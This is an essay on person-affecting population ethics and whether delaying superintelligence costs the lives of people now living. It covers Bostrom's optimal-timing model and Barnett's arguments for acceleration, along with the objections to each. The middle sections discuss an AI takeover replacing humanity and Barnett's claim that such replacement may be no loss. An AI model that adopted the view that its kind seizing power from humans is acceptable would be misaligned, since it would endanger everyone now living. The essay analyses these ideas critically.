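# The person-affecting argument that delaying advanced AI costs the lives of people now living

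## Person-affecting views and which people they count

Person-affecting views hold that one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for particular people. On these views, creating an extra happy person is not a gain in itself. The views belong to population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with choices about how many people will live and who they will be. A few writers have applied them to artificial intelligence and concluded that postponing advanced AI would lead to deaths among people now living, perhaps more than it would prevent. Their argument has four steps.

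1. What matters in a choice is how it goes for particular people. Happy people who would otherwise never exist add nothing to the case for either option.
2. People die all the time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the toll at 170,000 a day, and most people now alive will follow within some decades.
3. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, could bring cures and anti-ageing treatments that prevent most of these deaths. Any postponement leaves some people to die who would otherwise have lived.
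4. Superintelligence might instead kill everyone. By step 1, that disaster costs the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive, and the far larger number who might have come after them do not enter the sum. So a delay is worth having only if it lowers the danger to living people by more than it costs them in deaths along the way.

Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient deciding whether to risk surgery. Each day without the operation is fairly safe, but the risk accumulates. The comparison works only if the patient's own survival is all that is at stake, and step 1 limits the stakes to that.

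### The moral premise

The slogan for step 1, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people", comes from the philosopher Jan Narveson. Pummer's *Adding Happy People* traces it to page 80 of Narveson's 1973 paper "Moral Problems of Population". Narveson had already given the reasoning behind it in *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967), where he answered the stock objection that utilitarianism obliges us to have as many children as possible so long as they would be happy. He replied that every duty must arise on somebody's account. Suppose a king tells the people of Fervia that their general happiness will soon rise because a city of very happy Martians is joining the country. The average does rise, but no Fervian is any happier. Narveson thought that a happy birth raises the general happiness in the same way. Nobody who already existed gains from it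 directly, and the child is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before.

The main rival to person-affecting views is the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of well-being, whoever enjoys it. Creating a happy person then counts for as much as adding the same amount of happiness to an existing person's life. In *On Doing the Best for Our Children*, Parfit contrasted an "impersonal" principle, "We ought to increase happiness", with a "person-affecting" one, "It is better to do what affects people for the better."

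Few people who share Narveson's neutrality about happy lives extend it to miserable ones. If a couple know that any child of theirs would inherit a disease that causes pain from birth to death, the child's suffering gives them a strong reason not to conceive. If another couple know that their child would be happy but prefer their life as it is, hardly anyone thinks that the child's happiness gives them a moral reason to conceive. The procreative asymmetry combines these judgments into the view that we have reason not to create a miserable person, but no reason, for that person's sake, to create a happy one. Narveson explained it by arguing that one breaks a duty to relieve suffering only if somebody suffers whom one has failed to help. The first couple would create such a person by conceiving, while the second couple make nobody unhappy by remaining childless.

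Ordinary practice fits the neutral attitude. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, observes that when economists value safer roads, they count the people whose lives the roads save but ignore the descendants those people will go on to have, although the descendants' well-being would add up to far more. The total view also faces a well-known problem, which Derek Parfit named the repugnant conclusion. It implies that a huge population of people whose lives are barely worth living can be better than a smaller one in which everybody flourishes.

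### Three ways of counting

Person-affecting views differ on which people count. Frick (2014) distinguishes three answers in *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*. Presentism counts only existing people, those alive when the choice is made. Necessitarianism counts necessary people, those who will exist at some time whichever option one takes. Actualism counts everyone who will in fact exist, given what one does.

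Suppose superintelligence could be launched either today or in ten years, and assume for now that it works either way and that only two people matter to the choice, Ruth and Leo. Ruth is 78. She will live another sixty years if the launch is today, but only four if it is delayed. Leo will be born, in year five, only if the launch is delayed, and he would then have eighty good years.

On the total view the delay wins, with Leo's eighty years and Ruth's four against her sixty. Presentism reverses this. Only Ruth counts, sixty years beat four, and the launch should be today. Necessitarianism gives the same answer, because Leo's existence hangs on the choice. (The two part company over a child who will be born next month on either plan, and whom only the necessitarian counts.)

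Actualism is harder to apply. If the launch goes ahead today, Leo never exists, only Ruth's interests count, and launching was right. If the launch waits, Leo exists and his interests count too. Whether they favour the delay depends on whether getting a life worth living is a benefit. If it is not, nothing offsets the fifty-six years Ruth lost. If it is, Leo's eighty years outweigh her loss, and delaying was right too. Frick objects that whether an act is right should not depend on whether one performs it. Someone using actualism to decide about the launch would first have to know which option she was going to choose.

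If Leo's life would instead be one of unrelieved pain, presentism still gives no reason for his sake not to wait, which Frick finds implausible. Actualism does give one, since Leo will exist and suffer. Plain necessitarianism does not, but Frick discusses a variant Ben Bradley set out that counts the misery of anyone a choice creates but the happiness of necessary people only.

Nearly every child conceived after the choice is in Leo's position. A person grows from one particular egg and one particular sperm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that conception a split second earlier or later would very probably involve a different sperm and so produce a different person. Parfit asked how many of us could claim that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Superintelligence would presumably change where people work,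 where they live and whom they meet at least as much as those inventions did. Before long, the children conceived in a world with superintelligence would be different from those conceived in a world where it was delayed.

Bostrom wrote in a footnote to *Astronomical Waste* (2003), a paper on what is lost when technology is delayed, that effects on past and future people also matter in principle. But he argued that we can do little or nothing for the dead, and that any action with a large effect on the future is likely to replace one set of future people with another, so typically no future person is better or worse off for it. He made an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs. In practice, then, the interests of existing people count for most, and the choice between presentism and necessitarianism hardly matters for AI timing. *Person affecting views may be dominated* (2019), a post on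 Carl Shulman's blog, points out that those interests could be considerable, because with life extension, or with computers that speed up thought, people who exist anyway might experience enormously more than people do now.

### What extinction costs on these views

On a person-affecting view like Narveson's, the deaths of the living count in full if AI kills everyone, but the loss of the happy generations who would have followed does not count at all. Narveson held that a universe with people in it is not, as such, morally better than one without.

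The remaining loss is still very large, and Gregory Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, estimated the cost per life-year of preventing it. (Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential; Lewis modelled extinction.) He assumed that 7.6 billion living people had an average of 32.5 years left, or 247 billion life-years in total. He also assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and a project costing $1 billion a year that reduces this chance to 0.99 per cent. Each billion dollars then saves about a millionth of the 247 billion life-years, at about $4,000 per life-year. When Lewis varied the inputs, he got a mean of $9,200 per life-year and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. That is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than marginal health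 spending in rich countries.

These inputs are low by the standards of the debate about AI. One reader of the post tried a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within fifty years, and again supposed that $1 billion would reduce the risk by a hundredth, here from 10% to 9.9%. The result was $125 per life saved, compared with $3,000 or more for a leading malaria charity. So a person-affecting view does not justify ignoring the risk, but it does keep the risk from outweighing everything else. Without that limit, deaths during a delay could not weigh against the risk at all.

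Lewis notes that someone who counts only existing people will care mostly about extinction in the near future, since those people are dying off. Someone who also counts whoever will be alive when the disaster comes can object to a bomb set to go off in a thousand years.

Under the asymmetry, future people do count if their lives would be miserable. Pummer's *Future Suffering and the Non Identity Problem* defends a view on which the suffering in a possible life can require us not to create it, while the happiness in it can only permit us to. If launching advanced AI hurriedly makes a future full of suffering more likely than launching it carefully would, this gives us a reason to wait that doesn't depend on anyone now alive. This reason is awkward for advocates of AI safety, though. As another reader of Lewis's post pointed out, someone who counts future misery but disregards future happiness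 should arguably welcome extinction, because it rules out the misery.

The asymmetry also does not establish step 4 by itself. Frick defends the asymmetry but still holds that humanity's early end would be a grave loss. He thinks humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as many people think a species, a language or a great work of art is. In his view, this gives us reason to keep humanity going. The argument for speed depends on the stronger claim that extinction is bad only for the people it kills.

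### Objections and a defence

The fact that our choices affect who will exist is used to exclude future people from the calculation, but it also leads to the best-known objection to excluding them, the non-identity problem. In Parfit's depletion case, a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves everybody afterwards much worse off than people would have been under conservation. The later people have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so the choice is worse for none of them, and on a person-affecting view there is nothing wrong with it. Most people find that very hard to believe. The same reasoning would excuse a launch of superintelligence that suited everyone now alive and left later generations with poor but bearable lives. Frick considers a smaller case, in which a woman can easily have a very happy child instead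 of a different, moderately happy one, and shows that presentism, actualism and necessitarianism all fail to explain why she should.

Broome objects to neutrality itself. Suppose that adding a person is neutral in the sense that it leaves the world exactly as good as before. Then a world with an extra person at a modest level of well-being is as good as the world without her, and so is a world in which she has a higher level. The two larger worlds must then be equally good, which is false, because the second is better for her and worse for nobody.

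One can fall back on the claim that the larger world is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to the smaller one, just as two careers may defy ranking. Broome then compares three worlds. In A, a man lives eighty years and a certain woman never exists. In B, the man lives just as long and the woman exists, with a modest level of wellbeing. In C, she is much better off but he lives only sixty years, and her gain is large enough to make C better than B. Since B is not worse than A, and C is better than B, C is not worse than A. Yet C differs from A only in that the man loses twenty years and the woman is added, which was supposed to be neutral. Broome calls such neutrality "greedy" because it can cancel out a loss that would otherwise make the world worse.

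Broome applies this to global warming, which will kill millions of people and also change who lives afterwards, so on the greedy reading it may turn out not to be bad. The same reasoning can be applied to the timing of AI. A delay changes the whole later population, and this change could neutralize the deaths of those who die waiting. It could equally neutralize the deaths from a failed launch. Weighing one against the other would then give no verdict. But Broome is arguing against neutrality as a claim about which outcomes are better, and he allows that it may survive as a claim about responsibility. For example, a couple might make the world better by having a child and still do no wrong by declining. An advocate of speed could likewise appeal to what we owe to the living without making any claim about the goodness of outcomes.

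Frick's defence, which he published in shorter form as *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020), takes roughly that path. He thinks the usual views go wrong by treating well-being as something to produce, and then differ over whose to produce. Our reasons to benefit people, he argues, resemble our reasons to keep promises. I should not make a promise I cannot keep, but being able to keep a promise is no reason to make it. In the same way, I have reason to ensure that if I create a person, her life is worth living. If a decent life is impossible for her, I can comply only by not creating her. Otherwise, I can comply either by giving her such a life or by not creating her, so this gives me no reason to create anyone.

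To address the non-identity problem, Frick adds the principle that if I am going to create somebody, I have reason to create the person whose life will go better. He answers the puzzle about adding people, of which Broome's three worlds are a version, by arguing that the ranking of two outcomes can depend on what else one could have chosen. If he is right, one cannot simply infer how A compares with C from how A compares with B and B with C.

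The online essay *Against conditional beneficence* describes Frick's paper as widely regarded as the best defence of the asymmetry, but argues that he conflates two distinctions between kinds of reason. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, also criticise his account, though they consider it better than its predecessors. Pummer thinks that no defence of the asymmetry has succeeded, and that we have a good deal of reason to fill other planets with happy people.

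Even if Frick's repair holds, it complicates the argument about AI. If people continue to be born, his added principle, extended from one child to whole generations, favours the launch date after which lives will go better, whoever lives them. The unborn then have some weight in the choice of when to launch, and only the loss of their existence through extinction is still left out.

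## How Bostrom and Barnett argue from these views to faster AI

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom began with an apparent case for speed on the total view. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time, and each second of delay in settling it would mean the loss of more than ten trillion possible lives. (If computers built around the stars ran simulated minds instead, he put the loss at about 10²⁹ lives a second.) On the total view all of these are losses, so it seems that a utilitarian should want new technology as soon as possible.

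Bostrom argued that, on the total view, reducing existential risk matters far more than avoiding delay, because a delay loses only part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Galaxies last for billions of years, but any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. He thought the same conclusion held for many views besides strict utilitarianism, including those that discount the future somewhat or value extra people less as their number grows, provided that a significant part of what they value keeps adding up.

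### Two cases on a person-affecting view

On a person-affecting view, Bostrom's answer depends on whether anybody now alive will live to use the technology.

If nobody now living survives long enough to benefit, extinction cuts about 40 years from each of the six billion lives in progress in 2003. That is 240 billion life-years, close to the total Lewis later used. Bostrom placed this loss in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. Preventing it is very important but does not outweigh everything else, and what one ought to work on depends on where one can do the most good. There is no special reason to hurry in this case either, since the benefits would come too late for everyone who counts on this view.

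Now suppose that some people alive today might survive long enough to benefit, because medicine learns to halt ageing in time. Bostrom thought that people forecast technology too poorly to put the chance confidently below about 1 per cent. Those who survived might gain billions of subjective years of life, with greatly expanded mental powers. He admitted that extra wealth does little for people who already have plenty, but he saw no clear reason why extra life and mental capacity should lose their value in the same way. If they keep their value, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years is worth ten million years in expectation, compared with the 40 years at stake in the first case.

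This makes extinction much worse for people now living, because they would lose their chance at a much longer life. They would lose it just as completely if they died of old age the year before the treatments arrived, so a person-affecting utilitarian has to weigh the two risks against each other. She isn't satisfied if humanity survives to settle the galaxies but the people she cares about are dead by then. Bostrom concluded that she should emphasise speed and balance it against safety where the two conflict, whereas a total utilitarian should always choose safety.

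Bostrom returned to the point briefly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group post on the book, he held that the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because present people risk dying within the next century and advanced technology may save them. The post adds that once living people have a reasonable chance of very long lives, anyone with this view should again become wary of trading safety for speed, because they would have more to lose in a catastrophe. He ends the book by calling the reduction of existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". His position did not reverse between 2003 and his 2026 paper, which works out the person-affecting side in detail and leaves the impersonal side for another time.

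### Barnett on the assumptions behind safety first

Matthew Barnett, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, challenged the total-view half of Bostrom's argument in September 2023, in a contribution to the *AI Pause Debate (2023)* on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Barnett later co-founded the company Mechanize. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil's launch statement, *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025), describes the company's vision as realising the abundance from fully automated labour "as soon as possible".

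Most of Barnett's 2023 post is about enforcing an indefinite pause, by which he meant legal restrictions that hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed end date. He thought such a pause would probably need a world government, and plausibly a global police state, to last more than a few decades, because training AI keeps getting cheaper and any country that broke the pause could become immensely rich. He was unsure about brief pauses and sympathetic to compulsory liability insurance for AI companies and licences for deploying powerful systems.

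Only one part of the post is about how delay harms people now living. Barnett wrote that Bostrom's conclusion about total utilitarianism depends on four assumptions.

1. Value rises in line with resources, so that settling two equal galaxies is twice as good as settling one.
2. Existing people are replaceable. If everyone died painlessly and a different civilization immediately carried on our work, nothing bad would have happened.
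3. A delay does not change how valuable the eventual spacefaring civilization will be.
4. We should discount the future at a rate of about zero.

He found none of them overwhelmingly compelling but argued in detail only against the third. He asked why we should worry so much about giving AIs the right values if our descendants' civilization would be as valuable as ever after thousands of years of cultural and biological change. And if human values are fragile, they could also decay during a long delay.

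That objection is fair against waiting a million years but much weaker against waiting ten, since values do not usually drift far in a decade. The first and fourth assumptions are also stronger than Bostrom needs, given his point that the conclusion still holds with some discounting and some diminishing returns. As for the second, one can believe that eight billion deaths are terrible and that nobody can replace the dead, and still think that losing 10²³ future lives is worse. Bostrom needs those future lives to count for something. On a person-affecting view they do not count at all, whereas Barnett's four objections mostly reduce how much they count.

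### Replacement instead of extinction

In a 2025 post, Barnett gave another reason to leave the long-term future out of the decision. The total-view argument works well for an asteroid, because if one wiped out complex life, there might never be anyone to settle the galaxies. But AIs that killed humanity would presumably still exist afterwards, and they could build their own civilization and spread as far as we would have. A total utilitarian is supposed to care how much well-being there is, not which species has it, so it is unclear why she should count this future as lost. Barnett concluded that the usual case for delay depends on a preference for the human species as such. He compared an AI takeover to the ordinary succession of generations, in which everyone alive also dies and others carry on.

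In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, published on 26 January 2026, Barnett called this outcome a "catastrophe of replacement". (Longtermists hold that the effects of our choices on the far future matter enormously, often more than anything else.) He accepted that it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive. But he argued that if their deaths are the whole loss, we have to compare them with the lives that faster medical progress would save.

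Someone with a person-affecting view can reach that comparison without the replacement claim, because they already leave out the unborn, human or artificial, and can ignore what AIs would do with the galaxies. Barnett needs the claim because he is also arguing with people who accept the total view, and because he accepts part of that view himself. In 2025 he described his ethics as an attachment to his family, his friends and other living people, combined with an impartial utilitarian concern for whoever comes later. Commenting on Bostrom's 2026 paper, he wrote that he also puts substantial weight on person-affecting views. He therefore has both a person-affecting and an impartial argument for speed, and the replacement claim matters only to the impartial one.

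That support is the weaker of the two. Several readers of the 2025 post objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilization would be as good as a human one. They argued that future humans would share much of our culture and biology, and therefore much of what we value, while AIs that had seized power by force might share little of what we value. Barnett replied that an AI civilization might be better or worse than ours, and that since nobody knows which, we should suspend judgment and decide on grounds we can assess, such as the effect on people alive today.

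David Denkenberger, replying to Barnett's 2026 post, pointed out that the AI future and the human one would have to be almost exactly equal in value. If there are 10²³ future lives and the AI future is worth less by one part in twelve trillion, the shortfall equals eight billion lives. Anyone who leans even slightly towards thinking AIs would do worse therefore can't treat the far future as cancelling out. Suspending judgment only helps if it means refusing to do this kind of calculation. Barnett had said something similar in 2025, when he warned that acting on 51 to 49 odds would have us forever changing course on fragile evidence.

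Barnett gave Denkenberger a different answer in February 2026. He argued that the sum assumes that preventing a takeover now would keep humans in control for billions of years. If humans will eventually lose control anyway, prevention only delays this by a period that is very short by astronomical standards. Denkenberger agreed that eventual loss of control was likely but said that Barnett's argument required it to be certain. The arithmetic supports Denkenberger. Suppose an AI future is worthless and there is a one in a billion chance that preventing a takeover keeps humans in control for good. That chance is still worth 10¹⁴ lives. There are good reasons to distrust arguments that multiply tiny chances by huge numbers, but anyone who rejects the sum for those reasons is not relying on Barnett's claim that humans will eventually lose control anyway.

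One reader of the 2025 post argued that if we do not know what AIs will value, we should delay our replacement until we can find out. This seems right as far as it goes, because a pause is reversible, unlike a takeover. Barnett responded that delay carries a similar danger of locking in human values worse than those AIs would have had. He also expects that governments would extend a temporary pause by default. But a pause of a few years would have to last much longer than planned before it ruled out other futures as a takeover does.

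The AIs might also not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy their civilization. Barnett thinks this worry is confused because it assumes, without justification, that biological material has some special quality that computers lack. He notes that sophisticated AIs could well be conscious on functionalist theories, which explain the mind by what it does and not by what it is made of. Dylan Richardson replied that even conscious AIs might have minds quite unlike ours, perhaps with brief bursts of experience that begin and end with a task, or spurts of agony that stop only when humans give positive feedback. He doubted that such beings would build a civilization.

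That last possibility also matters for person-affecting views. Someone who holds the procreative asymmetry can ignore the happiness of Barnett's successors but still has to ask whether they would suffer.

### How much anyone can know about the far future

Barnett's 2026 post opens with a more general objection to longtermist arguments for caution. He points out that experts on housing policy have plenty of data and still disagree about what a policy will do over twenty or thirty years. He also argues that nobody would agree to a ruinous war because of a calculation that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years. Barnett sees no reason to treat AI differently. An advocate of delay would have to show that it permanently puts the world on a better path, which he considers an extraordinarily strong claim.

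If he is right, we can estimate how AI will affect people now living, but not how it will affect the far future. Even people who believe that future lives matter just as much as present ones should then act much as a person-affecting view recommends, at least on AI.

Charlie Guthmann replied that how clueless we are depends on the question. He could not name the animals in a picture of a rainforest, but he could guess that they eat and drink. Somebody who went back five million years and learned that humans were coming could not have predicted much about chimpanzees, but might have guessed that humans would dominate and that chimpanzee numbers would fall. The effects of human extinction are also easier to predict, because even though we may have no idea what people would do over the next million years, we know they won't do any of it if everyone dies.

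We don't know whether the future that extinction prevents would have been good. Guthmann raised this too, and it is as much a problem for Bostrom's argument as for Barnett's. But Barnett applies his scepticism unevenly, since his claim that AIs would likely build a civilization and might settle the cosmos is the kind of prediction he tells others to distrust. He could say that he makes it only for the sake of argument, to show that Bostrom's reasoning fails on its own terms. In that case the replacement claim can rebut a longtermist, but it gives no independent reason to think a takeover would be less than astronomically bad.

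Bostrom's original person-affecting case is open to the same scepticism, since it relied on a small chance of billions of subjective years. Barnett's version depends only on the claim that AI would give people now alive longer, healthier and more prosperous lives over a period of decades.

### AI that can kill and AI that can cure

Barnett supports that claim with an argument from symmetry. He writes that nearly every account of how AI might kill everyone depends on the AI being extraordinarily capable. He cites a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, in which AI quickly develops molecular machines at least as sophisticated as living cells. Barnett argues that technology that good could just as easily cure ageing, so anyone who counts the possible deaths from an AI takeover must also count the deaths from delaying AI.

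This is the part of Barnett's case that a person-affecting view needs, and it is partly right. If AI could soon master biology well enough to exterminate us, it could probably do a lot for medicine too. But being able to do both doesn't mean that AI would be equally likely to do either. One reader objected that curing ageing is a specific goal, whereas destroying humanity could be a side effect of almost any goal that an AI pursued on a large enough scale. "Just as easily" is true only if we can get AI to aim at the cure.

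Toby Tremlett described a case in which the symmetry fails even for abilities. People might use AI to develop a biological weapon that kills everyone before AI can run the world without us. Making a lethal pathogen takes much less skill than stopping people ageing, so an AI could be good enough for the first but not the second. Tremlett thought extinction by this route unlikely. If it happened, the power stations would fail and the AIs would stop too, so they would not replace us either.

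The benefits are also less certain than Barnett's argument suggests. Guthmann objected that one cannot claim ignorance about the harms and then treat the benefits as guaranteed. He estimates that new drugs would take at least about seven years to win approval even if AI could invent them instantly. If sufficiently advanced AI arrived in 2030, he would expect significant effects on the drugs people use only from the early 2040s. With a fixed lag like this, postponing AI by a year would still postpone the drugs by a year, but many of today's oldest people would die before the treatments arrived, however fast AI developed. If trials and regulators set the pace, delaying AI by a year may delay cures by less than a year.

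Another reader proposed a compromise: speed up specialised tools such as AlphaFold, an AI system for biology, while slowing down general AI. If this worked, it would remove much of the conflict between saving people now living and protecting them from AI. Barnett doubts that it would work. He answered that more money for medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, because they depended on other industries that did not exist yet, such as large-scale helium liquefaction. He expects that reversing ageing and cancer will likewise take progress across the whole economy. In his view, only general-purpose AI agents can bring that about quickly, and the qualities that make them so useful also make them dangerous.

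Barnett accepts that a delay would be worthwhile if it removed enough risk. His support for acceleration depends on two further beliefs, that AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and that waiting would hardly reduce that risk. He supports the second belief with the history of aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia, which became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He thinks recent language models have improved in the same way. But this method requires people to survive the mistakes, which is in doubt with an AI that could kill everyone. It also gives no obvious reason to go faster than we already are. The commenter titotal pointed out that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly.

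## How much risk a delay must remove to outweigh its deaths

About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. If advanced AI would have saved all of them, a one-year delay results in 62 million deaths that AI would have prevented. A reduction of 0.75 percentage points in the chance that AI kills everyone saves the same number of people on average, so a one-year delay has to reduce the risk by that much to break even. A ten-year delay has to reduce it by about 7.5 points.

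Barnett gives an example on each side of this line. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, and he would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point. The head count supports both choices. The first delay would lead to 62 million deaths and save about 800 million lives in expectation, while the second would lead to about 620 million deaths and save about 80 million lives. Barnett puts the deaths in a decade at "nearly a billion", which would require more than 90 million a year. Annual deaths are rising as the world's population ages, but not that fast. Correcting his figure doesn't change the result for his second example, but it matters in closer cases, because with a billion deaths a ten-year delay would have to cut the risk by about 12 points instead of 7.5.

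The head count gives a death during the delay the same weight as a death in human extinction. That is about right if AI would cure ageing, since an 80-year-old who dies a year before the cure misses centuries of life, as a child would. But the smaller the medical gains, the less risk a delay must remove to be worthwhile. Suppose people have 40 years left on average without AI, and AI would add ten. Someone who dies during the delay then loses ten years, while extinction costs the average person 50, so a year's delay has to reduce the risk by only 0.15 percentage points.

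### Bostrom's timing model

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He first compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, since world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, he assumes medicine can hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. Launching is better than never launching if the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97 per cent. If success adds only 20 years of life, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

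Hardly anyone is choosing between now and never, though. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building superintelligence eventually, as Bostrom notes. His next model therefore asks how long to wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. The wait that gives existing people the most expected years of life is

t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

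- t* is the best wait, in years.
- p₀ is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- r is the rate at which safety work lowers that chance. If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, r = −ln(1 − g), so a fall of 10 per cent a year makes r about 0.105.
- m₀ is the mortality hazard before the launch, meaning the share of living people who die per year. Bostrom sets it at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, to match the 40 years people have left.
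- m₁ is the mortality hazard after a successful launch, 1/1,400.

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best wait is zero.

The formula implies that one should launch as soon as the risk has fallen to a target of (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). With safety progress of 10 per cent a year, the target is 18.6 per cent. At that level, another year of research would remove just under two points of risk. During that year 2.5 per cent of the population would die, but almost a fifth of them would have died in the launch anyway, so the net loss is also about two points. Waiting any longer would lose more than it gained. A starting risk of 5 per cent is already below the target, so one should launch at once. From 20 per cent it takes eight months to reach the target, and from 50 per cent it takes 9.4 years.

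The best wait doesn't simply grow with the speed of safety research. With a starting risk of 20 per cent, it is zero if the risk falls by 1 per cent a year, 2.6 years if it falls by 50 per cent a year, and 1.3 years if it falls by 90 per cent a year. Very slow research isn't worth waiting for, and very fast research is soon done. The long waits come from combining a high starting risk with slow progress. For a risk of 95 per cent that falls by 1 per cent a year, the formula gives 31.4 years. (The table in the posted paper has 14.3 years here, which is the correct figure for a starting risk of 80 per cent and looks like a copying error.)

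### What changes the answer

These results depend heavily on the life expectancy of 1,400 years. Many people care less about benefits the further off they are, and Bostrom allows for this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. The 1,400 years are then worth only about 33, and a life expectancy of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now beats never launching drops from 97 per cent to about 44 per cent, and most of the waits get longer. They get shorter if life after the launch is much better as well as longer, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

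People may also value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth. Few of us would accept a coin flip that doubled our remaining life on heads and killed us on tails. Bostrom uses an estimate from health economics that doubling the length of a life makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. This makes the waits only somewhat longer, partly because he applies it after discounting, which has already reduced the 1,400 years at stake to the equivalent of about 65, even with each year after the launch counting double.

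The death rate matters more than either of these. Bostrom's 2.5 per cent a year is over three times the current rate of 0.75 per cent. He gets it by assuming that people with 40 years left on average face the same risk of death every year. In reality, most of the deaths come late. His model has 22 per cent of existing people dying in the first ten years of a delay, when the current rate would give about 7 per cent. So it greatly overstates how many people would die during a delay of a few years.

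Bostrom does not put 0.75 per cent into the formula, but doing so lengthens the wait from eight months to about 11 years. This overcorrects in favour of delay, because a constant death rate of 0.75 per cent would give people another 133 years on average, and today's population will die faster as it ages. A fairer test starts the rate at 0.75 per cent and raises it steadily, at a pace that leaves people with an average of 40 more years, which gives a wait of about seven years.

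The table shows how long it is best to wait at different starting risks if safety work cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year. The last two rows come from these recalculations, and the others are Bostrom's.

| Assumptions | 5% risk | 20% risk | 50% risk | 80% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
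| 3% discount rate, life twice as good after launch | none | none | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| The same, with diminishing value of extra years | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| Basic model, death rate fixed at 0.75% | none | 11 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| Basic model, death rate rising from 0.75% | none | 7 years | 13 years | 17 years |

Which column applies is disputed. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, cites a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded, and the mean was above 10 per cent. At 5 per cent, every row of the table gives an immediate launch. At 10 per cent, the basic model still does, but the version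 with a rising death rate gives a wait of almost three years. The researchers presumably assumed that more safety work would happen before AI became that dangerous, so their estimates for a launch today would be higher.

### How soon AI could lower the death rate

In the model, the death rate falls as soon as a launch succeeds. But Bostrom doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would reduce mortality quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach people all over the world. Even treatments developed by superintelligence might have to wait for trials, which is why Charlie Guthmann expected a lag of a decade or so before advanced AI had much effect on medicine.

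A fixed lag between launch and the resulting cures hardly changes the best launch date, because each year of delay still postpones the cures by a year. Adding a ten-year lag to Bostrom's basic model lengthens the best wait only from eight months to nine.

The break-even figure changes much more if trials and factories limit how soon the cure arrives. If a year's delay to AI put the cure back by only six months, for example, the delay would break even by removing less than 0.4 percentage points of risk.

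Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, through specialised AI or ordinary research. Bostrom imagines that we become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. Most people could then expect to survive a 50-year delay, with a lower total risk of death than they now face over ten years. It could make sense to use all 50 years for safety research. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. In the nearer term, he worries more that AI short of superintelligence will raise the death rate by helping people make biological weapons or by setting off a major war, which would be a reason to keep any delay short.

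### A pause just before launch

The models so far assume that safety research progresses at a constant rate. Bostrom expects it to speed up once researchers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not sharply distinguish from superintelligence. They could then test the actual system and use it to help with their work. Progress would slow again once they had solved the easier problems.

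In one of his scenarios, AGI is available now. The risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first 0.3 years, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the next five years, and 2 per cent after that. He keeps the 3 per cent discount rate and the diminishing value of extra years. The best pause is 1.3 years if the risk starts at 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80 per cent.

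These are exactly the points at which he assumes progress slows down. So the length of the pause mostly reflects his guess about how long the rapid progress would last, and he gives no data for that guess. The pause doesn't make the launch safe either, since a risk that starts at 50 per cent is still about 26 per cent after 1.3 years.

If safety research goes fastest once AGI exists, that is also a reason to reach AGI sooner and then pause, advice Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In another scenario, AGI is five years away, the risk starts at 20 per cent, and safety work in the meantime cuts it by 5 per cent a year. If we could choose how fast to develop AGI, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years.

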